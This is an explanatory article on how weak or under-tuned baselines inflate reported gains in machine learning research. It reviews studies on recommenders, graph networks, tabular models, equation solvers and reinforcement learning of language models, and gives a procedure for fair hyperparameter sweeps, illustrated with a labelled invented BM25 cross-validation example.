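Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone’s a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, showed how far a researcher could go by tuning only one side of a comparison. They ran seven neural recommenders on three datasets, first with hyperparameters they had picked arbitrarily from plausible ranges and then with tuned ones. These are the nDCG@10 scores, along with those of a method that recommends the most popular items to everyone:

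| Dataset | Worst tuned model | Best untuned model | Most popular items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.162 |
| Amazon Digital Music | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Epinions | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.045 |

On every dataset, the worst of the tuned models beat the best of the untuned ones. A researcher could therefore have tuned any one of the seven models, left the other six untuned, and reported that the tuned model beat six recent neural methods on three datasets.

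The experiment shows only what can happen, not what usually does. Some of the arbitrary settings worked so badly that most researchers would notice. Mult-VAE, for example, scored 0.006 on MovieLens with them and 0.294 after tuning. Recommending popular items also beat every untuned model on all three datasets, so including that baseline would have exposed the problem. It would also have exposed some tuned models, such as NGCF, a graph-based recommender that lost to it on all three datasets.

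EASE would have come first among the tuned models on every dataset. Even with a random value for its one hyperparameter, it would have ranked around the middle. A baseline with few settings is harder to run badly, so it is a useful check on comparisons where most other methods have many settings.

Shehzad and Jannach also read 21 papers from 2022 conferences to see how authors described their tuning. Six gave no information about the baselines' hyperparameters. Four reported using the defaults in public code or the values from the original papers. Only two gave the search ranges and final values for all methods and datasets. Ten shared code, but none of it included the baselines or the hyperparameter search. Shehzad and Jannach stress that poor documentation doesn't prove poor tuning, and that their own earlier papers have the same gaps.

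### Copied tables in graph-based recommenders

Papers on graph-based recommenders have copied baseline scores from one another. These recommenders treat users and items as points in a network and connect each user to the items they chose. *Challenging the Myth of Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Anelli, Malitesta and colleagues, 2023) traced where six well-known papers got their baseline scores. The first, on NGCF, reported new runs for every baseline. The DGCF paper copied some of the NGCF paper's scores, and the next three, on LightGCN, SGL and UltraGCN, also combined copied scores with new runs. The sixth, on GFCF, took its baseline results from the LightGCN paper.

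The authors usually defended their comparisons by saying they had used the same data and splits. Several of the papers also shared authors, who would have known how the earlier runs were done. That defence holds for the data, but it doesn't show that anyone had tuned the baselines well. Four of the six papers included only one or two non-graph baselines, and none tested nearest neighbours.

Copied settings can understate the performance of DGCF itself. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) ran the developers' released code with the single set of hyperparameters supplied for all datasets. On Gowalla, a dataset of places people visited, DGCF reached a recall@20 of 0.133, compared with 0.179 in the original paper. Anelli and colleagues had tuned DGCF and got 0.173, and Shehzad and colleagues got similar results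 when they used those settings in the original code. A researcher who ran DGCF as supplied would therefore have understated its recall by about 0.04. One likely cause was the batch size, which was 1,024 in the released settings and 2,000 in the tuned ones.

DGCF is one of five recent methods in that study, all of which try to infer what a user wants at the moment. The researchers tuned six simple methods, with 35 to 50 settings for each one that had any, and at least one of them beat every intent-aware method. Two of the five, DCCF and BIGCF, used the same data, so their recall@20 scores form a short history:

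| Dataset | DCCF (2023) | BIGCF (2024) | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 0.189 | 0.206 | 0.245 |
| Amazon Book | 0.092 | 0.099 | 0.152 |
| Tmall (online shopping) | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.116 |

BIGCF beat DCCF on all three datasets, but by less than the best simple method beat BIGCF. For the baselines that both papers report, most scores match to the last digit. This strongly suggests copying, though both groups used the same evaluation code.

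The DCCF paper also put its baselines at a disadvantage by fixing the embedding size, the length of the list of numbers that represents each user and item, at 32 for all of them. Three of the other papers fixed it at 50 or 64 for some or all methods, and one stated that it did so "for a fair comparison". A shared embedding size, like a shared learning rate for optimizers or LoRA variants, is fair only if it suits every method equally.

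The simple methods also took far less time. On a fashion dataset from Alibaba, Shehzad and colleagues needed almost 33 hours to train KGIN, another of the five. ItemKNN took under three minutes and had a recall@20 of 0.122, higher than both the 0.102 they measured for KGIN and the 0.114 KGIN's developers had published.

They caution against concluding that complex recommenders never help, and cite as a counterexample Anelli and colleagues, who replicated the results of all six graph-based methods and then added tuned simple baselines. On the Yelp data, the random-walk method RP3β came second. The graph-based papers had therefore left out a strong competitor, but a more complex method could still beat it.

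Most of this evidence concerns a fairly small set of methods. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, a 2026 survey, found that only six algorithms appeared ten or more times in the reproducibility studies it covered, and it lists NeuMF and LightGCN among the commonly reused algorithms. Tuning also remains a problem in new work. Berling and Svahn (2025) describe it as often underreported or inconsistently applied.

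### Graph transformers and the networks they replaced

Outside recommender systems, researchers use graph neural networks for data such as molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are links. In a message-passing network, each node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours, so information travels one link per layer. A graph transformer lets every node use information from every other node directly.

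The Long Range Graph Benchmark, released in 2022, collected tasks meant to depend on distant nodes. Its first results put transformers well ahead of message-passing networks such as GCN, a simple design from 2017, and later papers on graph transformers commonly reprinted those baseline scores. In *Where Did the Gap Go?* (2023), Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues retuned both kinds of network. The table compares GCN with GPS, a design that combines message passing with a transformer.

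| Task | GCN, original | GCN, retuned | GPS, original | GPS, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptide function (average precision, higher is better) | 0.593 | 0.686 | 0.654 | 0.653 |
| Peptide structure (error, lower is better) | 0.350 | 0.246 | 0.250 | 0.251 |
| PascalVOC-SP, image regions (F1, higher is better) | 0.127 | 0.208 | 0.375 | 0.444 |

On both peptide tasks, the transformer's lead disappeared. The most important setting was the depth of the prediction head, the last part of the network, which turns the nodes' numbers into an answer. The original runs had given the message-passing networks a head with a single linear layer, and a deeper head greatly improved their results. Head depth doesn't affect how far information travels through the graph, which the benchmark was supposed to test.

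GPS stayed ahead on the image task. Tuning improved GCN by 0.081 there and GPS by 0.069, so the gap between them barely narrowed. The best message-passing network, GatedGCN, reached 0.388 after tuning, still well below GPS's 0.444. Tuning therefore removed the evidence for transformers on only some of the tasks.

Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, ran a similar test on node classification, the task of labelling each node of a large graph. They retuned GCN and two other classic networks, which then matched or beat recent graph transformers on 17 of 18 datasets. The settings that mattered were dropout, normalisation (rescaling the numbers between layers), the number of layers, and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Normalisation helped most on large graphs, while residual connections and extra layers helped most on graphs where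 linked nodes tend to have different labels.

On Roman-empire, a graph built from the words of a Wikipedia article, GCN's accuracy rose from about 74% to 91%, one of the largest changes. Polynormer, a graph transformer, remained ahead at just over 92%.

A GCN with normalisation and residual connections is arguably no longer the GCN of 2017. The same objection applies to the retuned LSTM of Melis and colleagues, which also had extra connections. If such parts are treated as a new design rather than as options, less of the 17-point rise counts as tuning. The distinction matters less for the claim that graph transformers are needed on these datasets, because a network without a transformer did almost as well.

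### Pretrained models for tables

Results on tabular data are more mixed, and the newer methods often keep a lead after researchers tune the baseline. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, have been the usual choice for data in rows and columns for years. Common packages include XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The newer competitors are tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which their developers pretrain on many synthetic tables. An analyst gives the model labelled rows as examples, and it predicts the missing labels in one pass without further training or hyperparameter search.

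Lafrance (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*, tested whether TabICL also works on images, sound, text and other data that another program has converted into lists of numbers. An earlier version of the benchmark had found gains of 41 percentage points over an untuned linear classifier on three audio datasets. When Lafrance added XGBoost to the baselines and tuned it with 50 trials, that group of very large gains disappeared.

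Lafrance replaced a linear classifier with one that can fit curved boundaries between classes and also tuned the replacement, so the result doesn't show what tuning alone would have done. Part of the 41 points may have come from the original baseline being the wrong kind of model, which tuning the linear classifier would not have fixed.

Smaller gains remained. Across 35 datasets covering all the types of data, the new method performed almost the same as the strongest tuned baseline on 30. On the other five, all audio or speech, it had an average gain of 12.6 points. The new method won or tied on 94.3% of the 35 datasets when Lafrance picked its best variant using the test data, but on only 77.1% when he used validation data.

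A study from November 2026 separates the effect of tuning more cleanly. Polas (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn*, looked at models that predict which customers are about to leave. An earlier benchmark had reported that TabICL v2 beat XGBoost by 9.23 points on an online-shopping dataset, but had run XGBoost at its library defaults. The measure was PR-AUC, which rewards a model for ranking the customers who leave above those who stay. Polas ran a similar comparison with both default and tuned trees:

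| Model | PR-AUC | TabICL v2's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, library defaults | 0.906 | 6.1 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.923 | 4.4 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 0.927 | 4.0 |
| TabICL v2, untuned | 0.967 | – |

TabICL v2 led default XGBoost by 6.1 points. In the identity for the reported gain, this is the sum of a 4.4-point lead over tuned XGBoost and the 1.7 points XGBoost gained from tuning, if we take the tuned score as XGBoost's best and ignore any shortfall in TabICL v2's score. Comparing against tuned CatBoost instead of tuned XGBoost cut the lead by another 0.4 points. The two steps together removed about a third of the lead, but TabICL v2 still won in all five random splits of the data. The newer TabPFN-3.5 was 5.8 points ahead of tuned CatBoost.

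Polas's lead over default XGBoost was smaller than the original 9.23 points, but he had used different splits and removed 556 duplicate rows. His experiment doesn't show which of these changes reduced the lead. It also covers only one dataset, whose origin is unknown.

His main comparison used five telecom datasets and measured how much profit a company would make by offering incentives to the customers each model selected. TabPFN-3.5 significantly outperformed the best tuned trees on two datasets, by 1.9% and 7.6%. On a third, from the operator Orange, it was ahead in all ten splits, but the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. No model was clearly better on the other two, which are fictional datasets made for teaching.

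Tuning the trees further would probably not have changed this. Polas first gave each package 25 to 40 trials. When he gave LightGBM and CatBoost 200 trials on three of the datasets, the best tree model's profit changed by less than 1% on each. The model version mattered more. TabPFN-2.5, an earlier release, and TabICL v2 were each significantly ahead of the best tuned trees on only one of the five datasets. These results support an advantage for the latest model on some data, but not the much broader claim that foundation models beat trees.

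TabArena, a benchmark that Erickson and colleagues launched in 2025 and continue to update, covers a wider range of tables. It includes results for methods both at their default settings and after tuning, so a later paper can copy a baseline's tuned score instead of its untuned one. According to Polas, foundation models do best on TabArena's small datasets, while gradient-boosted trees remain strong on the larger ones. TabICL v2's developers report that their model, without tuning, beat a tuned ensemble of TabPFN-2.5 configurations.

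Lafrance found that his method clearly beat the strongest tuned baseline on four of 59 TabArena datasets and roughly matched it on the other 55. Most of those baselines were tree-based models tuned for 50 trials, while his method was not tuned separately for each dataset.

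## How often baselines are weaker than they should be

The cases so far show that weak baselines can produce large reported gains, but not how common such baselines are, because researchers often chose methods or benchmarks where they already doubted the results. Measuring this directly would require re-tuning the baselines in a large random sample of papers, which would take an enormous amount of computation. Researchers have instead counted signs of weakness that they can find by reading papers, such as a better published score for the same baseline. Each count uses its own definition of "weak", and some include faults that tuning would not fix.

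### Better scores already in print

The largest count comes from graph learning. For *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a score another paper had already published for the same method on the same dataset.

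That figure depends heavily on how many results a paper contains. Of the results that Ritzert could compare, only 16.8% had a significantly better score published earlier. If each result had an independent 16.8% chance of being out of date, a paper with six results would have a 67% chance of containing at least one that was. The 16.8% figure is therefore the better guide to how often a given baseline score is out of date. It rises to 24.8% if scores published later also count.

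Fewer papers had out-of-date results on the Open Graph Benchmark, whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard of the best known scores.

Ritzert also measured how much difference the better scores would make, using the ratio

**share of gap closed = |best score elsewhere − score in the paper| / |best score by any method − score in the paper|**

In 38.5% of cases, a better score that another paper got with the same baseline closed at least half the gap between the listed score and the record for the dataset. For example, if a paper lists a baseline at 70, another paper got 74 with it, and the record is 78, the better score closes half the gap. The share of cases where at least half the gap closed was 26.2% on citation datasets and 75.0% on the Long Range Graph Benchmark, where a retuned GCN holds the record on one of the peptide tasks.

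A large ratio can come from a small gain in points. If the paper reports 77.8 for the baseline, the better score is 78.0 and the record is 78.1, the baseline closes two-thirds of the gap by gaining 0.2 points. The 38.5% measures how often a better score would change the baseline's standing, but not how many points authors left out.

### What counts as significantly better

When both papers gave a standard deviation, Ritzert used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

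**t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)**

Here m is each paper's average score, s its standard deviation and n its number of runs. Suppose two papers report 80 and 81 for the same baseline, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 over four runs. The standard error of the difference is 0.35, so t is 2.8. This exceeds the threshold of about 2.45 for significance at the 5% level. With the same standard deviations and number of runs, the scores would have to differ by at least 0.87 points to be significant.

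When Ritzert couldn't find the number of runs, he assumed four, which makes the test stricter if the true number is higher. With ten runs in each paper, a difference of 0.47 points would be enough to pass it.

The test is much looser for papers that don't report standard deviations, and about one in five still don't. If only one of the two papers reported a standard deviation, Ritzert treated the other paper's score as exact. If neither did, he counted any difference as significant, even 80.0 against 80.1.

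He also made no correction for multiple comparisons, and he compared each score with the best earlier one, which was probably high partly by luck. Suppose 50 papers run the same baseline equally well, each with four runs and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true value is 80, their averages will vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.25. The highest will be about 80.56, so the test will flag any paper that reports less than about 79.7. Around 11% of papers would fall below that by chance, and a paper with ten such baselines would have a 70% chance of at least one flag.

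Luck on that scale can't explain most of Ritzert's results. His collection has about 250 results per dataset, spread over many methods, so few baselines can have 50 earlier scores. But the calculation shows that a large share of papers could fail this check even if no baseline had been under-tuned.

The scores Ritzert compared may also come from different versions of a method or different test conditions. He merged entries such as "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)", and he acknowledges it is unclear whether a GCN may include extras such as skip connections. A paper that ran the plain 2017 design could therefore look out of date.

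Extraction errors could make the count too high or too low. On ten papers that Ritzert checked by hand, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct. At that accuracy, about 220 of the 27,723 entries would be wrong, and one wrongly high score could cause every later paper that used the method to be flagged. He used outlier detection to catch some of these errors. The program also found only 63.9% of the results it should have found, and the missing ones probably include some better scores, which would make the count too low.

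Even a real difference between scores may not be due to tuning, since the better score could come from a different implementation. Some authors also couldn't have used the better score because it appeared after they had finished their experiments.

Ritzert found another kind of weak comparison by looking at multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple neural networks that ignore the links in a graph. In 57.3% of the papers that used the small dataset Cornell, the best known MLP score beat every other kind of method. He used the best MLP score from any date, so some papers may again be compared with results published after them. The result may reflect Cornell itself more than tuning, because a dataset on which the links don't help is a poor test of graph methods.

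### Equation solvers run at unequal accuracy

Engineers predict the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as velocity change over space and time. A standard solver divides space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate answers faster.

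McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every paper that applied machine learning to a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They left out one popular family, physics-informed neural networks, because researchers already know that these are slower than standard solvers. They found 82 papers, of which 76 claimed to beat the standard solver. They classed a baseline as weak if the comparison broke either of two rules:

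1. Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
2. Use an efficient standard method for the equation in question.

By this definition, 60 of the 76 papers (79%) had a weak baseline. Two more were doubtful, and 14 had a strong one.

Researchers typically break the first rule by comparing a network with the solver that produced its training data. They run a standard solver on a fine grid to get accurate examples, train the network on them, and report how much faster the network is. But the network is less accurate than the solver, which would also be faster on a coarser grid. The paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator, a widely cited network of this kind, reported times of 0.005 seconds for the network and 2.2 seconds for the solver, and claimed speedups of up to a thousandfold. When McGreivy and Hakim compared the network with a different solver on a much coarser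 grid, the network on a graphics processor was only seven times as fast as the solver on a laptop.

Breaking the first rule is close to under-tuning, because grid resolution is a setting. The baseline runs at a resolution suited to generating training data rather than to speed. About 35 of the 60 papers broke only this rule. The other 25 or so used an inefficient method or program, sometimes at unequal accuracy as well, and tuning the settings would not fully fix those comparisons.

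De Lara and Ferrer reported that their neural method was 22 to 75 times as fast as a solver that approximates the solution with polynomials of degree 28. McGreivy and Hakim reran the comparison with the same type of solver, changing little besides the degree, which they lowered to 9. The neural method was then 4 to 10 times slower than the baseline.

McGreivy and Hakim reran the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines. The stronger baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original in nine cases and beat the neural method in seven. The ten papers aren't a random sample, because McGreivy and Hakim mainly chose highly cited papers on simple problems that they could reproduce.

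The 79% also depends on McGreivy and Hakim's judgment of which solvers are efficient. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure, and emailed every paper's authors to ask about possible mistakes. They received 15 replies, covering 23 papers. The authors agreed with the assessment in seven replies, disagreed in six and supplied further information in two. McGreivy and Hakim changed six of their 76 entries as a result.

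### Why published wins overstate the share

McGreivy and Hakim calculated the 79% only from papers that claimed a win. If the other six papers all had strong baselines, 73% of all 82 would have weak ones. Researchers may also never publish the comparisons their methods lose, which is a bigger problem.

Surveys of published comparisons can overstate how common weak baselines are if researchers publish only the comparisons in which a new method wins. Suppose researchers make 100 comparisons, half with weak baselines and half with strong ones. A new method wins 45 of the 50 against weak baselines and 15 of the 50 against strong ones. If they publish only the wins, 45 of the 60 published comparisons (75%) have a weak baseline, compared with 50% of all the comparisons they made.

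McGreivy and Hakim found evidence of such selective reporting in the papers on physics-informed neural networks. They examined 60 papers that had used a standard solver to check accuracy, so the authors must have known roughly how long the solver took. Only seven reported the network's efficiency relative to the solver's. Of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 61 reported the comparison in the abstract.

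McGreivy and Hakim also classified 232 abstracts from papers that cited a well-known article in the field. They found that 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. They acknowledge that selective reporting is not the only possible explanation, but weak baselines probably appear more often in published papers than in all the experiments researchers run.

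Among the 76 papers, those with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements, as the identity for the reported gain would predict.

### Language models scored too low before training

When researchers train a language model further, the baseline is often the same model before the extra training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers problems such as maths questions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. If researchers test the original model with a poor prompt, the reported gain will be too large.

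In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on such training. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with the developer's official score or one from a standardised evaluation. They concluded that most of the papers had significantly understated the starting model's score, and that in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the starting model did when scored properly.

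They suspected several causes, including unsuitable prompts, programs that failed to find the answer in a response, poor sampling temperatures (which control how random the output is) and short limits on response length. Most of these are settings that a sweep could improve. Failure to extract the answer is closer to an implementation fault, and small rules in the scoring program can affect it. For example, *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a rule in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of maths models. If the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the program has extracted something else, the program looks for a letter in the text.

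Chandak and colleagues picked the seven papers for their popularity, so a pattern found in most of them is weak evidence about the field as a whole. They also relied on published scores instead of rerunning the models. Some of the official scores came from prompts that included worked examples. They accepted that this comparison wasn't fully fair, but argued that training should at least beat what a prompt can achieve without it.

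Their first case was *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that even random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The paper reported 49.4% accuracy for the starting model, while the standardised evaluation gave 64.3%. In Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, the reviewers subtracted about 15 points from every gain, which left roughly 15 points for training on correct answers, 5 for random rewards and none for rewarding only the answer's format.

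This subtraction assumes that better evaluation would raise the starting model's score but not the trained model's. If it raised both by 15 points, the gains would stay the same. Shao and colleagues supplied the missing evidence by testing the starting model with five prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
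| Sober | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

They then trained the model with each prompt. Starting scores with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts differed by up to 13.8 points, but final accuracy was similar. A better prompt therefore raised the baseline without raising the final score much, as the subtraction requires. The next table applies the subtraction to the paper's main results, which used the default prompt.

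| Reward | Accuracy after training | Gain over default prompt | Gain over SimpleRL-Zoo prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Incorrect answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 10.3 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| Format only | 63.2% | 13.8 | 0.0 |

Changing the prompt could have produced nearly half of the gain from correct answers and all of the gain from format. Using the placeholder text as the baseline prompt would shrink the gains further. But Shao and colleagues warn that random text doesn't always help, so the placeholder's high score is probably partly due to selection.

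In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team agreed that prompts make baseline numbers differ between papers, but said their results held across several prompts. That is a fair defense of the claim that training on flawed rewards can help this model, but not of the size of the gains they originally reported.

Better formatting doesn't fully explain the effect of the prompts. The "Math Problem:" prompt gave fewer readable answers than the default but was more accurate, and the placeholder text beat the Sober prompt despite giving fewer readable answers.

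Test questions in the pretraining data may also have contributed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) considered whether meaningless rewards might cue Qwen to recall memorised answers. Shao and colleagues also tested the models on AIME 2025, a contest newer than the models. Training on correct answers had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This fits the memorisation explanation, but the questions were also much harder than those in MATH-500.

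Another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reported that training on a single example raised the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding any response with a readable final answer, right or wrong, and reached 65.0%. So 29 of the 37.6 points could come from learning the format. They report the remaining 8.6 points in the abstract of the final version.

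In this case, the untrained model often failed to reach an answer. About 40% of its responses contained repeated text, which may have kept it from finishing. Answer extraction was not the main problem. When Wang and colleagues had a second language model look for the correct answer anywhere in each response, the untrained model scored 35.8%, almost the same as with the ordinary scoring program.

For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they also tried a stronger baseline, putting the single training example in the prompt with a worked answer. This raised accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, compared with 79.2% after training. Training therefore added 28.2 points over the plain prompt but only 3.8 over the better one. The better prompt took some work to find, though. Wang and colleagues had found the example by training the smaller model on 1,209 problems, and one of Qwen's official examples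 raised accuracy only to 54.0%.

### The counts side by side

The last three rows of the table recall counts from earlier sections.

| Field | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph learning (Ritzert) | Papers from a collection of 885 | At least one result significantly below an earlier score for the same method | 67.1% |
| Graph learning (Ritzert) | Individual results from the same papers | Significantly below an earlier score for the same method | 16.8% |
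| Fluid equations (McGreivy and Hakim) | 76 papers claiming to beat a standard solver | Unequal accuracy or an inefficient solver | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning (Chandak and colleagues) | 7 popular papers | Starting model scored below other published figures | "most" |
| Document search (Yang and colleagues) | 109 papers using Robust04 | Baseline below the median original TREC system that used titles only | 33% |
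| LoRA variants (Lee and colleagues) | 64 papers | Fixed learning rate | 72% |
| Recommender systems (Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues) | 12 neural methods that could be run | Lost to a tuned simpler method | 92% |

Averaging these shares would give a meaningless number. Ritzert's two figures, for example, average 42%, but they differ by a factor of four, even though they come from the same data, because one is a share of papers and the other is a share of results.

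The counts also measure different things. A fixed learning rate is risky, but it may happen to suit the baseline. A neural recommender can lose to a simpler method that its paper never included, even if the baselines in the paper were well tuned. Only the LoRA count is directly about tuning, and it covers what authors did, not how many points the baselines lost.

None of these studies sampled machine learning as a whole. McGreivy and Hakim counted only papers that claimed to outperform their baselines, Chandak and colleagues chose papers that had attracted attention, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could test only methods whose code and data they could get to work. Weighting the shares by sample size would not correct for these selection effects, and it would let graph learning dominate the result because Ritzert automated the reading and so covered more papers.

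## How to run a fair sweep over baseline settings

Researchers can avoid most under-tuned baselines by following the same procedure for every method in a comparison:

1. List every setting that could change the baseline's score, including options that appear only in the code. Nobody tunes a setting they have overlooked.
2. Give each setting a range wide enough for the best value to fall well inside it. If the winner is at the end of a range, a better value may lie just beyond.
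3. Fix the budget before the first run, and write down whether it counts trials or computation. Otherwise it is tempting to stop tuning the baseline while the new method is still ahead.
4. Choose a search method that suits the number of settings, because a grid that is cheap for two settings is unaffordable for seven.
5. Pick the winning values on validation data, so that the final score doesn't include the luck of the selection.
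6. Rerun the winner with several new seeds and average the results, since a single run may have been lucky.
7. Publish the ranges, the number of trials, the chosen values and the score at each budget. Readers can then judge whether more tuning might have changed the result.

### Settings, ranges and search methods

Google advises researchers to sort hyperparameters by their role in the experiment. In a comparison of two optimizers, the choice of optimizer is the "scientific" hyperparameter, because the experiment measures its effect. The learning rate is a "nuisance" hyperparameter, which researchers must tune separately for each optimizer. Anything they hold constant, such as the size of the network, is "fixed".

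Tests on AlgoPerf, Dahl and colleagues' benchmark for training algorithms, suggest which of an optimizer's hyperparameters should get the most trials. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues tried 100 combinations of hyperparameter values for each of four optimizers on nine tasks and checked where the best 10% fell in each hyperparameter's range. A hyperparameter needs careful tuning if its best values fill only a narrow part of its range. By this measure, the learning rate was consistently one of the two most important hyperparameters. Momentum, which controls how much past gradients count, also mattered for most of the optimizers.

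A good learning rate for one task was often a poor one for another. For the optimizer AdEMAMix, the best learning rates for reconstructing MRI scans barely overlapped with those for three other tasks, and didn't overlap at all with those for two more.

A search range may be too narrow if the best values cluster at its limit. Fregonara and colleagues found that most of their best values lay well inside the limits, but on CIFAR-10 the best training lengths clustered at the maximum of 141,000 steps. They also capped the learning rate for all eight of their language models at 0.0001, although the published recipe for one of them, ELECTRA-small, uses 0.0003. These limits matter little for their question of how much test-set tuning adds to a score. In a comparison between models, however, the learning-rate cap could put ELECTRA-small at a disadvantage, so each method should have its own ranges.

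The number of trials in a grid is the product of the number of values tested for each setting. Ten values of one setting and six of another need 60 trials, while seven settings with four values each need 16,384. Random search lets researchers stop after any number of trials, and it tests more values of each setting than a grid with the same number of trials. If only the learning rate matters, a 10-by-6 grid tries at most 10 learning rates, while 60 random trials try 60. Changing one setting at a time, as Wen and colleagues did, needs few trials but can miss values that work only in combination.

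Rerunning with new seeds can also change the outcome of a comparison. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) analysed AlgoPerf's first contest, where an entry passed a task only if it reached the target in at least three of five repeats. On one image-recognition task, only one entry passed. Three others, including the baseline, reached the target at least once but in fewer than three repeats.

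### BM25 with 830 questions and no validation set

BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and no validation set, so Meng and colleagues chose BM25's k1 and b on the test questions. Five-fold cross-validation would avoid this without any new data:

1. Shuffle the questions and divide them into five folds of 166.
2. Run BM25 at every setting in the grid on all 830 questions, and save the score for each question.
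3. Set one fold aside, and find the setting with the highest average score on the other 664 questions.
4. Record that setting's scores on the 166 questions set aside.
5. Repeat for the other four folds, then average all 830 recorded scores.

A reasonable grid has ten values of k1 (0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160) and six of b (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.75, 0.9 and 1). It includes the defaults of both Anserini and Lucene, so the best setting can't score below either default on the questions used for selection. The larger values of k1 double at each step because raising k1 from 1 to 2 changes the scores far more than raising it from 101 to 102.

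The sweep takes 60 × 830 = 49,800 searches. Tuning on all the questions at once would take just as many, since the folds only determine which saved scores go into which average. BM25 has no random seed, so one run per setting is enough. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Fold set aside | Chosen k1, b | Score on the other 664 questions | Score on the 166 set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
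| 1 | 10, 1 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 2 | 10, 1 | 60.6 | 61.5 |
| 3 | 20, 1 | 61.0 | 59.4 |
| 4 | 10, 1 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| 5 | 10, 1 | 60.9 | 60.0 |

The score to publish is the average of the last column, 60.5. The setting k1 = 10 and b = 1 averages 60.8 over all 830 questions, but that average comes from the same questions used to choose the setting. Four of the five folds led to the same setting, so the choice doesn't seem to depend on a few unusual questions.

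An easy mistake is to calculate a five-fold average for every setting and publish the highest. BM25 isn't trained on the questions, so a setting's five-fold average is its score on all 830. Choosing the highest is therefore tuning on the test set, which inflates the reported score. Fregonara and colleagues cite papers from 2006 and 2010 that describe the same inflation under cross-validation.

If an agent uses BM25, trying all 60 settings on every question would require 49,800 agent runs. It takes far fewer runs to choose k1 and b by a search score, then run the agent once per question with the setting chosen for that question's fold. The score should reflect how the agent uses the results, so recall@5 is better than recall@100 for an agent that sees only the top five documents.

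Any other method with settings to tune should use the same five folds. The researchers can then compare the methods question by question, which cancels much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others.

### Best values at the edge of the grid

In the invented results, b = 1 is at the edge of the grid in every fold. This is acceptable because BM25's formula sets that limit. At b = 1, BM25 corrects fully for document length, and a larger value would give nonsensical scores. With b = 1.2, a document a tenth of the average length would have a length factor of 1 − 1.2 + 0.12 = −0.08. If k1 were 20, one occurrence of a query word would give a term-frequency part of 21/(1 − 1.6) = −35, so the document would rank below one that didn't contain the word.

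The parameter k1 has no such upper limit. If 160 won, the search would have stopped there only because the researcher ended the grid there. The remedy is to add 320 and 640, count the extra trials in the budget, and repeat the selection for every fold.

The range for k1 doesn't need extending further if the score stays level each time k1 doubles, even if the best value is at the upper edge. As k1 grows, the term-frequency part of BM25 approaches f/L, the word's count divided by the length factor, and the ranking stops changing. A best value of k1 = 0 is also acceptable, because at that setting BM25 already ignores repeated words completely.

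### What an equal budget means

*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* recommends giving every method an identical budget for choosing its settings. This is simple when the methods are alike, but less so when they differ in cost or in their number of settings. Suppose a baseline has two settings and takes an hour per run, and a new method has six settings and takes four hours. Here are three budgets that someone could call fair:

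| Rule | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Equal trials | 60 trials, 60 hours | 60 trials, 240 hours |
| Equal computation | 240 trials, 240 hours | 60 trials, 240 hours |
| Tune until scores stop improving (invented figures) | 40 trials, 40 hours | 200 trials, 800 hours |

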